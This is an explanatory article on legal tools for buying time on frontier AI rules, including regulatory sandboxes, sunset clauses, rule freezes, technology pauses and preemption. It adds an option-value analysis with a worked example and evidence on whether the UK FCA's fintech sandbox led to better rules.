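# Regulatory sandboxes, sunset clauses and moratoria as ways to buy time on frontier AI rules

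## What are the ways to buy time on AI rules?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on huge amounts of data, and a single model may write software, draft letters and answer medical questions for millions of people. Laws that single out such models need a measurable threshold. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

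Many lawmakers expect frontier AI to need rules but don't know which ones. Senator Bernie Sanders said in his office's March 2026 statement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, that Congress "is way behind where it should be in understanding" the AI revolution. Legislation also moves slowly compared with the technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

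A legislature can write AI rules now and risk getting them wrong, or it can use one of several legal tools to put off part of the decision. Some of these tools let a regulator learn about the technology up close, while others take away the power to act on any new knowledge for years.

### The tools

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A company might, for example, test a medical chatbot on a few hundred volunteers for a year while officials follow the results. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, dates the idea to 2016, when Britain opened a sandbox for financial technology. The relaxation can be modest. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that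 firms in an EU sandbox escape administrative fines under the Act if they meet certain conditions, but must still pay for any damage they do to others.

A waiver is a regulator's permission for a named party not to follow a particular rule, usually with conditions and an end date. For example, an aviation authority might let a single company fly drones beyond the pilot's sight for two years, provided the company reports every accident. Sandboxes often use waivers, but a regulator can also grant one without a testing programme.

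A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Federal Communications Commission's power to auction radio spectrum, for example, had an expiry date of March 9, 2023. More than two years later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), a draft section of a budget bill, proposed a new expiry date of September 30, 2034.

A postponement delays the start of obligations that a legislature has already enacted. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, for example, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. That date worried companies because technical standards were missing, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August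 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

A rule freeze is a law that temporarily forbids a regulator or lower level of government from making or enforcing certain rules. The same committee print from 2025 contained one that would have stopped American states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Supporters sometimes call a freeze a learning period because they expect regulators and industry to gather experience during it.

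A technology pause is a law that temporarily forbids building or deploying a technology. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a list of safeguards.

Lawmakers can combine these tools in one statute, and a bill's name may mention only some of them. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said he would include a ten-year freeze on rules in his planned "AI sandbox" legislation.

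### One word for two opposite measures

The House committee's freeze and Sanders's pause are both called moratoria. The freeze would have stopped governments from enforcing rules while companies kept building, whereas the pause would stop companies from building while governments wrote rules. A politician who "supports an AI moratorium" could therefore want either.

The two camps also give the same justification, which adds to the confusion. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), a commentary in favour of freezing state laws, argues that a moratorium would "allow Congress time to develop a comprehensive national framework". Sanders, arguing for the data-centre bill, said that "a moratorium will give us time" (quoted in Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*). *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter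 of March 2023, used "moratorium" in Sanders's sense. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not.

A rule freeze and a technology pause differ in whom delay harms. AI companies lose little under a freeze if Congress never passes a national framework, so they have little reason to press for one. A pause costs them money every month until a new law ends it, which gives them a strong reason to press for that law. Among the public, a long freeze harms people who would benefit from a safety rule, while a long pause harms people who would benefit from the technology.

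### Preemption

The best-known proposals to freeze AI rules come from the United States and depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress legislates for the whole country, but each state also has its own legislature, with a general power to protect health, safety and welfare. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even where state laws conflict with it.

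*Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), describes two ways Congress can preempt state law. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. Implied preemption occurs when courts infer an override from the statute's structure and purpose. They may find, for example, that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state additions, or that nobody could comply with both sets of rules. Courts have also struck down stricter state rules after concluding that Congress meant the federal rule to be a ceiling. A federal AI law could therefore displace state safety rules that its text never mentions. Congress can guard against this with a savings clause, which shields certain state laws.

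After Congress failed to pass a freeze on state AI laws, the White House issued an executive order against them, but an article in Tech Policy Press points out that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws or ban states from regulating AI.

When Congress preempts state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. This is the main historical finding of *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study of how Congress handled earlier technologies. For nutrition labels, for example, Congress wrote demanding national rules that states could enforce but not change. The Obernolte and Trahan draft follows this pattern for AI. It would impose transparency and independent audit requirements on frontier developers and displace state laws on model development. The displacement would last three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt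 States for 3 Years* (2026).

The 2025 freeze would have removed state rules without replacing them. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, calls it "a prohibition, not preemption". Frazier and Thierer, who defend the freeze, classify it as ordinary express preemption. Their label is more accurate, since a federal statute that overrides state law is preemption whether or not it replaces that law. But O'Donoghue's underlying point still matters, because someone harmed by an AI system is in a different position if a federal rule exists.

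Frazier and Thierer also dispute the history. They cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a 1998 law against certain internet taxes as cases in which Congress overrode the states without creating a new regime. Both are real precedents, but neither stopped states from regulating a whole technology while leaving no federal body in charge of it. The telecommunications law operated alongside an existing federal regulator, and the internet law dealt only with taxation.

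The Constitution may also limit Congress's power to freeze state AI laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that, under a Supreme Court holding, Congress cannot simply bar states from legislating in a field but must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. If courts applied that holding strictly, a freeze without such a scheme might not survive a challenge. No court has had the chance to decide, because the Senate struck the proposed freeze on July 1, 2025.

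An alternative to a freeze or a permanent federal takeover is for Congress and the states to divide authority over AI step by step, over a period of years. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues for this approach. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the governance of many past technologies developed this way, with Congress stepping in quickly when a state went too far.

### Four questions to ask of any tool

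The labels say little about how a particular law will work. Four questions bring out the differences that matter for later safety rules.

A measure often covers more or less than its name suggests. The 2025 freeze would have left states free to apply general laws, such as consumer protection, if they treated AI and comparable software alike. The data-centre bill would stop new construction, but a company could still train a more powerful model in the data centres it already has.

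Buying time is useful only if somebody learns something. A sandbox lets a regulator watch a product in use, but a policy note from CybeRights concludes that AI sandboxes will deliver their promised benefits only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. The data-centre bill would require quarterly public reports on energy, water, noise and jobs. These would give Congress a lot of information about data centres but almost none about what the models inside them can do. The 2025 freeze required no reports, despite the talk of learning that surrounded it.

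**Who can still act if harm appears?** In an EU sandbox, the national authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can reduce a serious risk. Under the 2025 freeze, Congress and federal agencies would have kept their powers, as Frazier and Thierer stress, and courts could still have heard claims under general law. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on whether those bodies would act and whether a general law fits the harm. For example, a law against deceptive advertising does not require a developer to test whether a model could help build a weapon.

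Legislatures often fail to act, so the default outcome of a measure deserves as much attention as its stated purpose. If nobody acts by the end date, a law with a sunset clause expires, whereas postponed duties take effect. The data-centre bill has no end date, so its pause would last until a later law expressly ended it.

The table gives the usual answers for each tool. A particular statute may depart from them.

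| Tool | What is suspended, and for whom? | What information comes back? | Who can still act if harm appears? | What happens on the end date if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Some rules or penalties, for the firms in the programme | Test results, which the supervisor sees directly | The supervisor, who can stop the test, and the courts | The test ends and the ordinary rules apply |
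| Waiver | One rule, for one named party | Whatever the conditions oblige the holder to report | The regulator, if it can revoke the waiver | The rule binds the holder again |
| Sunset clause | Nothing at first, then the whole law for everyone | Experience of the law in force, if someone reviews it | Whoever has powers under the law, until it expires | The law lapses |
| Rule freeze | The power to make or enforce certain rules, for a regulator or lower government | Often none, unless the law orders a study | The legislature that imposed the freeze, and bodies outside its scope | The power to regulate returns |
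| Technology pause | Building or deployment, for the firms it covers | Research and reports, but little experience of the product | Every regulator, with its existing powers | The activity resumes, unless the pause is open-ended |
| Postponement | Duties already in the statute, for the firms that owe them | New standards and guidance, if they arrive in time | Authorities, under the rules already in force | The duties begin |

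The last column describes what happens if the legislature does nothing. It can instead extend a freeze, postpone a duty twice or make a temporary measure permanent. The US Senate's Byrd rule, which keeps unrelated policy out of budget bills, began as a temporary measure and became permanent in 1990.

### Legal and practical foreclosure

Foreclosure means losing the ability to put a safety rule into effect later. In legal foreclosure, a law forbids the rule. In practical foreclosure, the rule would still be lawful, but legislators can no longer pass it or officials can no longer enforce it.

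Within a few weeks in 2025, the House and a Senate committee produced two kinds of moratorium on state AI laws. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts the House's direct ten-year ban with the Senate committee's version, which tied the restriction to federal funding from a $42 billion programme to extend broadband. O'Donoghue observed that people disagreed about whether the Senate wording would also have bound states that turned the money down. Even if it did not, she expected many states to choose broadband over AI laws. In that case, states that could afford to refuse the money would have stayed free to regulate, but poorer states might have been unable to use that freedom.

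Political pressure can have a similar effect without a statute. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes an executive order requiring federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, along with direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Legislators there could still lawfully pass an AI bill, but at greater political risk.

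A third way that a freeze on state AI laws could foreclose federal rules in practice is by reducing the pressure for them. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. Car makers, for example, began asking for national emissions standards only after New York and Pennsylvania looked ready to follow California. If that pattern holds for AI, a freeze would remove one of the main reasons for companies to accept a federal law, and Congress would be less likely to pass one even though it remained free to. Supporters of a freeze expect the opposite, that a quiet period would help Congress write a better framework.

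Legal foreclosure is fairly easy to identify because the prohibition is in the statute, and it normally ends when the prohibition does. Practical foreclosure is harder to prove, because someone has to judge which rules a legislature would otherwise have passed, and it can last longer. A state that lets its AI specialists go during a ten-year freeze would regain its legal powers in the eleventh year, but it would have to rebuild its expertise to use them.

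## When is waiting better than regulating now?

Lawmakers who delay regulating AI may learn which rules it needs but may also lose the chance to impose them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A few years earlier, two economists had worked out how to value waiting when a decision is hard to reverse.

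### The Collingridge dilemma

While a technology is young, governments can change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms become clear, but by then people and companies rely on it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

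More research removes only part of the early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies keep changing, and that their effects become evident only as companies deploy them widely and other institutions build on them. For example, nobody could have measured how chatbots affect homework before pupils had them. Legislatures are also slow, so the period of easy control can end while a bill is still in committee. Legal scholars call this slowness the "pacing problem", and it compounds the dilemma, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

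The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised societies to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, and he called the expense of fixing a mistaken decision its "control cost". According to Genus and Stirling, he also identified features that make a technology hard to redirect, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases.

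Frontier AI fits this description only in part. The data centres that train the models are large, expensive and full of specialised chips. But if a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. How hard a model is to control therefore depends partly on how its developer releases it, and a legislature could regulate releases before it knows exactly what harm to expect.

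### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop natural land. Because development is irreversible, only leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. If people will learn more about the land's value over time, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value, or option value for short.

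Suppose a development has an equal chance of eventually bringing a gain of 30 or a loss of 20. A developer who had to decide today would build, because the average result is a gain of 5. A developer who could wait to learn the outcome would build only in the good case, for an average gain of 15. The difference of 10 is the option value, which equals the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) derive the general formula in *Quasi-Option Value*. They also stress that waiting can still be the wrong choice. In this example, the developer should build at once if doing so would bring in more than 10 of extra income in the meantime.

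Waiting has this value only if it brings information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing if the decision-maker's ignorance cannot be resolved. When the information arrives, the decision-maker must also still be free to choose.

Option value can favour delaying either a law or a technology, because both can be hard to reverse. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats the law as the irreversible investment, since a legislature cannot recover the cost of making a rule that turns out badly, and this favours delaying the law. But if releasing a powerful model is the irreversible step, the same theory favours delaying the release. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions but may not be able to reverse the warming either.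 Choosing between a rule freeze and a technology pause therefore requires comparing how hard each mistake would be to undo.

Fagan and Khan, in a paper on the timing of legal rules, list four conditions under which the model by Parisi and colleagues favours delay:

- The costs of lawmaking are unrecoverable.
- The legal environment is becoming more certain.
- The value of the rule is growing over time.
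- The rule's immediate benefits are small.

The second condition is doubtful for frontier AI, because each generation of models raises new questions. People who think current models are dangerous would also reject the fourth. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* argues that the less precise a law is, the shorter the delay should be, because general wording leaves room to adapt. By that reasoning, a legislature could pass a general duty of care for AI developers sooner than a detailed list of tests.

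### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to make the trade-off precise. It covers two periods. A safety rule prevents all harm from a technology and costs 10 per period, including any benefits that people lose because of it. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, it does 60 of harm in each period without a rule. Otherwise it does none.

If lawmakers wait, they have no rule in period one. Let *x* be the chance that they learn of the harm and can still act on it in period two. Lawmakers could instead pass a rule that lapses after period one unless somebody finds harm. Let *s* be the chance that an unneeded rule ends, and assume for now that they always renew a needed one.

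| Choice | Cost if harmless (80%) | Cost if harmful (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No rule in either period | 0 | 120 | 24 |
| Wait, then act if possible | 0 | 120 − 50*x* | 24 − 10*x* |
| Rule that lapses unless renewed | 20 − 10*s* | 20 | 20 − 8*s* |

A permanent rule causes a loss of 10 twice, or 20 in total, whether or not the technology is harmful. Having no rule causes no loss if the technology is harmless, but a loss of 60 twice, or 120 in total, if it is harmful. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the expected loss from having no rule is 24.

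Waiting also causes no loss if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful, the public suffers 60 in period one. In period two, there is a probability *x* that lawmakers impose a rule costing 10, and a probability 1 − *x* that the public suffers another 60. The total is 60 + 10*x* + 60(1 − *x*) = 120 − 50*x*. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 24 − 10*x*.

The lapsing rule costs 10 in period one in every case. If the technology is harmful, renewal costs another 10, for a total of 20. If it is harmless, the rule survives by mistake with probability 1 − *s*, so the expected total is 10 + 10(1 − *s*), or 20 − 10*s*. The expected cost is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (20 − 10*s*), which is 20 − 8*s*.

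Waiting beats a permanent rule only if 24 − 10*x* is less than 20, so *x*, the probability that lawmakers learn and act, must exceed 0.4. If they are certain to do so, waiting costs 14, and the saving of 6 is its option value. But a lapsing rule that always ends when it isn't needed costs only 12, because it also prevents the harm in period one. If *s* is the probability that an unneeded rule ends, waiting beats the lapsing rule only if *x* exceeds 0.4 + 0.8*s*, so *x* must exceed 0.8 when *s* is 0.5. If *s* is 0.75 or more, waiting cannot beat the lapsing rule because *x* cannot exceed 1.

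The result depends heavily on the probability of harm. If it is below about 17 percent, even never regulating is better than a permanent rule, so waiting is better whatever *x* is. Above about 29 percent, the permanent rule is better even if *x* is 1. Two people who agree about how governments behave may therefore still disagree about waiting if they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

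### Rules that hide the evidence

The example assumed that legislators would know whether to renew the lapsing rule. But if the rule prevents all harm, a harmful technology looks just like a harmless one at the end of period one. If legislators therefore let the rule lapse in both cases, the rule costs 10 in period one, and there is then a 20 percent chance of losing 60. The expected cost is 22, which is more than that of the permanent rule.

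Whether this problem is serious depends on where the evidence comes from. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "dependent" when only going ahead can produce the information, and "independent" when it comes from elsewhere. An oil company, for example, has to drill some wells to find out whether a field contains oil worth extracting, while biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They think learning in environmental decisions is often better described as independent, but they call this an empirical question.

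Before an AI model is released, a laboratory can test whether it can write malicious software, so a rule that restricts release need not stop that research. But finding out whether millions of people become too dependent on a chatbot requires people to use it. A small supervised release could supply some of this evidence, although it might miss effects that appear only at scale.

Economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions depending on how they treat learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024) finds that learning through real-world use generally favours faster adoption because it reveals harms sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. *Risk Ceilings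 and Development Deadlines* (2026) summarises the result as support for an adaptive speed limit, which gives the best worst-case guarantee. These results are theoretical and don't show how quickly a real regulator learns.

### Harm that lawmakers cannot undo

Waiting also looks worse if a late rule cannot stop all the harm. Suppose half of the harm in period two would continue even after lawmakers acted, perhaps because criminals had already copied a dangerous model. A late rule would then cost 10 and leave 30 of harm in place. Even if lawmakers were certain to learn and act, waiting would cost 12 for period one and 8 for period two, a total of 20. The permanent rule also costs 20, so waiting could at best match it.

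Waiting is riskier for some AI risks than others because some harms are harder to repair. A company that discovers its hiring software is biased can change the software and compensate the applicants, but nobody can fully compensate the victims of a pandemic.

### Early rules that outlive their purpose

Early rules can also be hard to undo. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, observes that American agencies calculate a rule's costs and benefits when they issue it, but their assumptions can quickly become outdated. The rule may survive anyway because the agency has other priorities, because inaction is easier or because regulated firms want to keep it. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, found that three decades of growing environmental information apparently had only a limited effect on American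 environmental law. *Dynamic Rulemaking* notes that every president since Jimmy Carter has ordered agencies to re-examine existing rules. Agencies probably do too little of this on their own, since presidents keep repeating the order.

All this suggests that *s* is often low, which removes much of the advantage of a rule that is supposed to lapse. But a legislature too slow to end an unneeded rule may also be too slow to pass a needed one. If *x* and *s* are equal, the lapsing rule is better than waiting whatever their value, provided that legislators renew it when they should. Someone who favours waiting because governments rarely correct their mistakes therefore needs to explain why governments would correct the mistake of having no rule.

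### The case against early rules

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for relying on courts instead of legislatures. General laws on injury, contracts and crime already apply to AI, and judges can adapt them case by case as disputes arise. A special AI statute requires legislators to guess how the technology will develop. They lack the detailed and changing knowledge that a good guess would need, and the best-organised companies will influence the result. Dickinson expects such statutes to protect established firms from competitors, discourage experiments and then become outdated. He draws on earlier work by Adam Thierer, who also argues for a learning period for AI.

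In the worked example, this objection applies to the assumption that the rule prevents all harm. If an ill-informed permanent rule prevented only half the harm, it would cost 20 and leave an expected harm of 12, for a total of 32. Never regulating would be better, with a total of 24. With these figures, a permanent rule has to prevent at least five-sixths of the harm to be worthwhile, and lawmakers who understand little about a technology may not write a rule that effective.

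Heavy regulation can also do great harm. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied four decades of changes to American medical-device rules. When regulators moved a device type from the strictest class to a moderate one, patent filings and submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to control groups. Rules that hold back that much invention could easily do more harm than they prevent. But the study also covers many cases in which regulators relaxed a strict rule, so strict early rules are not always permanent.

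Relying on general law also has drawbacks. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. Product liability is the sort of general law that Dickinson prefers, so companies may hold back on innovation even without a special statute. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt and can show who was responsible. This works reasonably well when a chatbot gives one patient bad advice, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company at fault.

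### What determines whether lawmakers can still act?

*x* is the chance that four things all go right. Somebody must gather evidence of the harm, an agency must have the staff and authority to use it, the industry must be unable to block a rule, and lawmakers must be willing to act on a warning. If each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have gone right, *x* is only about 0.41, barely above the level at which waiting beats a permanent rule.

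Companies see most of the evidence about frontier models first, so a freeze that requires no reports, like the 2025 proposal in Congress, could leave lawmakers knowing little more than they did at the start. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that information about AI risks may become available only after intervention has become costlier or less effective. It suggests that policymakers may need to amend safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Acting on interim results would give policymakers more time but also lead to more false alarms.

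An agency also has to turn the evidence into a rule. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, which is one reason they depend on industry experts. Dickinson treats this as a reason for restraint, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because delay doesn't improve an agency unless a legislature uses the time to give it specialists and legal powers.

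Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) describes how US agencies must answer public comments, show that a rule's benefits justify its costs and then defend the rule in court. An agency facing a new technology often lacks the facts to do any of this, so it postpones the rule. Meanwhile the young industry grows, hires lobbyists, forms a trade association and employs more voters. By the time the agency has enough evidence, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule. Companies that expect this have a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

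Public habits can have the same effect without any lobbying. In Wansley's hypothetical, mobile phones cause cancer. Restricting them would probably have been possible in 1990, when the United States had about 5 million subscribers, but would be far harder now that nearly everyone has one. He is less sure that governments should act early to prevent this kind of entrenchment, since a majority's wish to keep a technology is a legitimate reason not to restrict it.

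Wansley admits that he cannot prove his claims in the abstract, and he relies on examples such as fracking and e-cigarettes. Large industries also sometimes want regulation, as car makers did once more states seemed likely to adopt their own emissions rules. Growth makes an industry better able to block a rule, but whether it tries depends on what it expects to face without that rule.

Lawmakers may also ignore a harm until it becomes a disaster. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) examines agencies that respond cautiously when a new product does not fit their existing rules. The legal scholar Tim Wu had argued that agencies should begin with "threats", such as warning letters and guidance documents, because these are flexible and less likely to lock in a mistake. Cortez replies that a temporary approach can become a weak permanent one, and that agencies then tend to keep it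 until a tragedy or another massive failure revives interest in regulation.

Cortez's main example is the FDA's treatment of computerised medical devices, which began about 25 years before his article. The agency relied on tentative guidance, which became outdated as computers changed medicine. The Federal Communications Commission also began with threats when it dealt with the internet, but it soon turned them into binding rules and enforced them. The comparison covers only two agencies, which dealt with different industries, but it suggests that a cautious start does less damage if the agency quickly follows it with a decision. The FDA eventually tried a new approach, and Cortez's later article, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes plans to move some scrutiny from products to firms, and from before sale to after it.

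If lawmakers act only after a disaster, the worked example makes waiting look better than it is. The harm of 60 in period one might be spread so thinly that nobody reacts, which makes *x* low. Harm dramatic enough to force a response could be much greater than 60.

Cortez and Wansley propose different ways to avoid this. Cortez would let agencies use threats only for a short time before binding action, and he suggests that agencies worried about acting too soon experiment with timing rules, such as sunset clauses. Wansley would let an agency impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while it runs controlled experiments. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start making a rule or lift the moratorium. The experiments would produce evidence, and the moratorium would stop the industry from becoming entrenched in the meantime. But Wansley acknowledges that such experiments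 may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, and that a moratorium is difficult once the affected interest groups have mobilised. Both limits apply to frontier AI, because its developers already lobby governments and nobody could test its worst possible harms on a sample of the public.

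## Did sandboxes for financial technology lead to better rules?

Wansley's experiments would take place while a moratorium kept the technology off the market. Finance already has something like that moratorium, because a company generally needs a licence before it can take deposits, sell insurance or manage other people's savings. A sandbox can let a company serve real customers before it qualifies for a full licence, and the regulator can use what it learns to improve the rules for everyone.

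Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox for financial technology (fintech) to applications in June 2016. Other regulators quickly copied it. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) drew on 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries.

### How the British sandbox works

According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), a firm can take part if it carries out or supports financial business in the UK and its product is genuinely new and offers consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need a sandbox test and be ready to run one. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, it counts against a firm if its business easily fits the existing rules or if it already has a supervisor who could answer its question. The FCA's *Sandbox eligibility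 criteria* also list likely harm to consumers and a product that seems designed to get around regulation as warning signs.

A firm applies with a plan for its test. At first the FCA ran two six-month test periods a year, but firms can now apply at any time. Each successful applicant gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which rules apply. Tests are usually short and involve a limited number of customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a guide for applicants, describes the main tools:

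- Restricted authorisation is a licence that covers only the agreed test.
- Individual guidance explains how the FCA would interpret its rules for that test.
- A waiver or modification relaxes an FCA rule that would be too difficult to follow during the test.
- A no-enforcement-action letter promises that the FCA will not discipline the firm over the test. The FCA offers one only if it cannot use guidance or a waiver.

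The FCA can waive its own rules but not national or international law, so a company testing a savings app, for example, must still obey data protection law. A no-enforcement letter lasts only as long as the test. It covers only disciplinary action by the FCA, so a customer who loses money can still make a claim against the firm.

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool, so most participants got a smaller licence and a lot of advice rather than freedom from the rules. This did not help some start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance, because they could not meet the initial requirements for insurers even for a small test. Their alternative was to sell policies backed by an established insurer.

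The FCA applies standard safeguards to every test and adds others to suit the product. When companies tested money transfers using digital currencies, the FCA often made them guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Firms offering automated financial advice usually needed a qualified adviser to check the software's recommendations. One company promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of its value without interest. The FCA made the company hold extra capital to cover those loans.

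Every firm also needs an exit plan, so it can stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few customers signed up. When a test ends, the firm reports the results to the FCA. It can then apply for a full licence, change its business or drop the product.

The FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50. Of those 50 firms, 41 went on to test. The other nine could not, for reasons such as failing to secure a partner. Three-quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were preparing for a wider launch.

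### Did the firms benefit?

The FCA hoped that its supervision would reassure investors. At least 40 percent of the firms that completed testing in the first round received investment during or after their tests. But the FCA had chosen firms with new and promising products, and investors might have backed them anyway. Two groups of economists tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from that of this selection.

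*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) starts with the 118 firms that the FCA accepted in five rounds between 2016 and 2019. Removing large companies and firms with incomplete records left 56. The paper compares firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted all of them, so the result cannot simply reflect a difference between accepted and rejected firms.

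Firms that had entered the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital than firms still waiting, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 percent. The effect faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15 percent.

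Timing could still distort these results, because firms may apply when their product is nearly ready and they would be seeking money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five rounds and reached a different conclusion. They paired each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. They compared the two groups to see how well the selection process picked strong firms, and compared participants before and after entry to see whether they did better afterwards.

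Participants were larger than firms outside the sandbox, averaging 22 employees against 11, and somewhat more likely to raise money. But Hellmann and colleagues found no significant improvement in fundraising after firms entered. In the raw figures, participants raised capital in about 20 percent of quarters before entry and 16 percent afterwards.

Hellmann and colleagues think the results may differ partly because the two teams adjusted differently for characteristics such as a firm's age and location. Both samples are also small. The fundraising comparison by Hellmann and colleagues included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The two studies provide good evidence that the sandbox attracted and selected promising firms, but weaker evidence that it made them more successful.

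Hellmann and colleagues also looked at companies that never took part in the sandbox. Two to three quarters after firms in an industry entered the sandbox, more new start-ups appeared in that industry, and after a year more of its existing start-ups raised money. The team tested several intervals and only these gave clear results, so chance may have played a part. A growing industry could also attract sandbox applicants first and other start-ups soon after.

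If the effect is real, imitation may explain it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, a website where the public can buy small stakes in start-ups. The platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Competitors then knew the FCA would probably accept the same arrangement from them. A regulator can thus change how it applies a rule across a whole industry without changing the rule's text.

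### Did regulators change their rules?

People disagree about what a better rule would be. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), a free-market think tank, values sandboxes because they help regulators write rules that are friendly to business and innovation. Someone more worried about harm would also want the tests to show where rules are too weak.

In its 2017 report, the FCA does not trace any rule change to a sandbox test. It says only that it will use what it learned in its policymaking and supervision. The tests did show the FCA things it might otherwise have missed. For example, it saw first-hand that banks were refusing accounts to certain kinds of start-up, which stopped some firms from testing as planned. Waiving FCA rules could not solve that problem, because the refusals were the banks' own decisions.

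Evidence from other countries comes mainly from the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) by the World Bank and CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people. The survey team approached 62 regulators and received 31 responses. When asked whether their innovation programmes had led to regulatory changes, 11 regulators said yes and 13 said no. The question also covered programmes other than sandboxes, such as advice desks, so some of the 11 may have been referring to changes that those programmes prompted. The regulators were also judging their own work.

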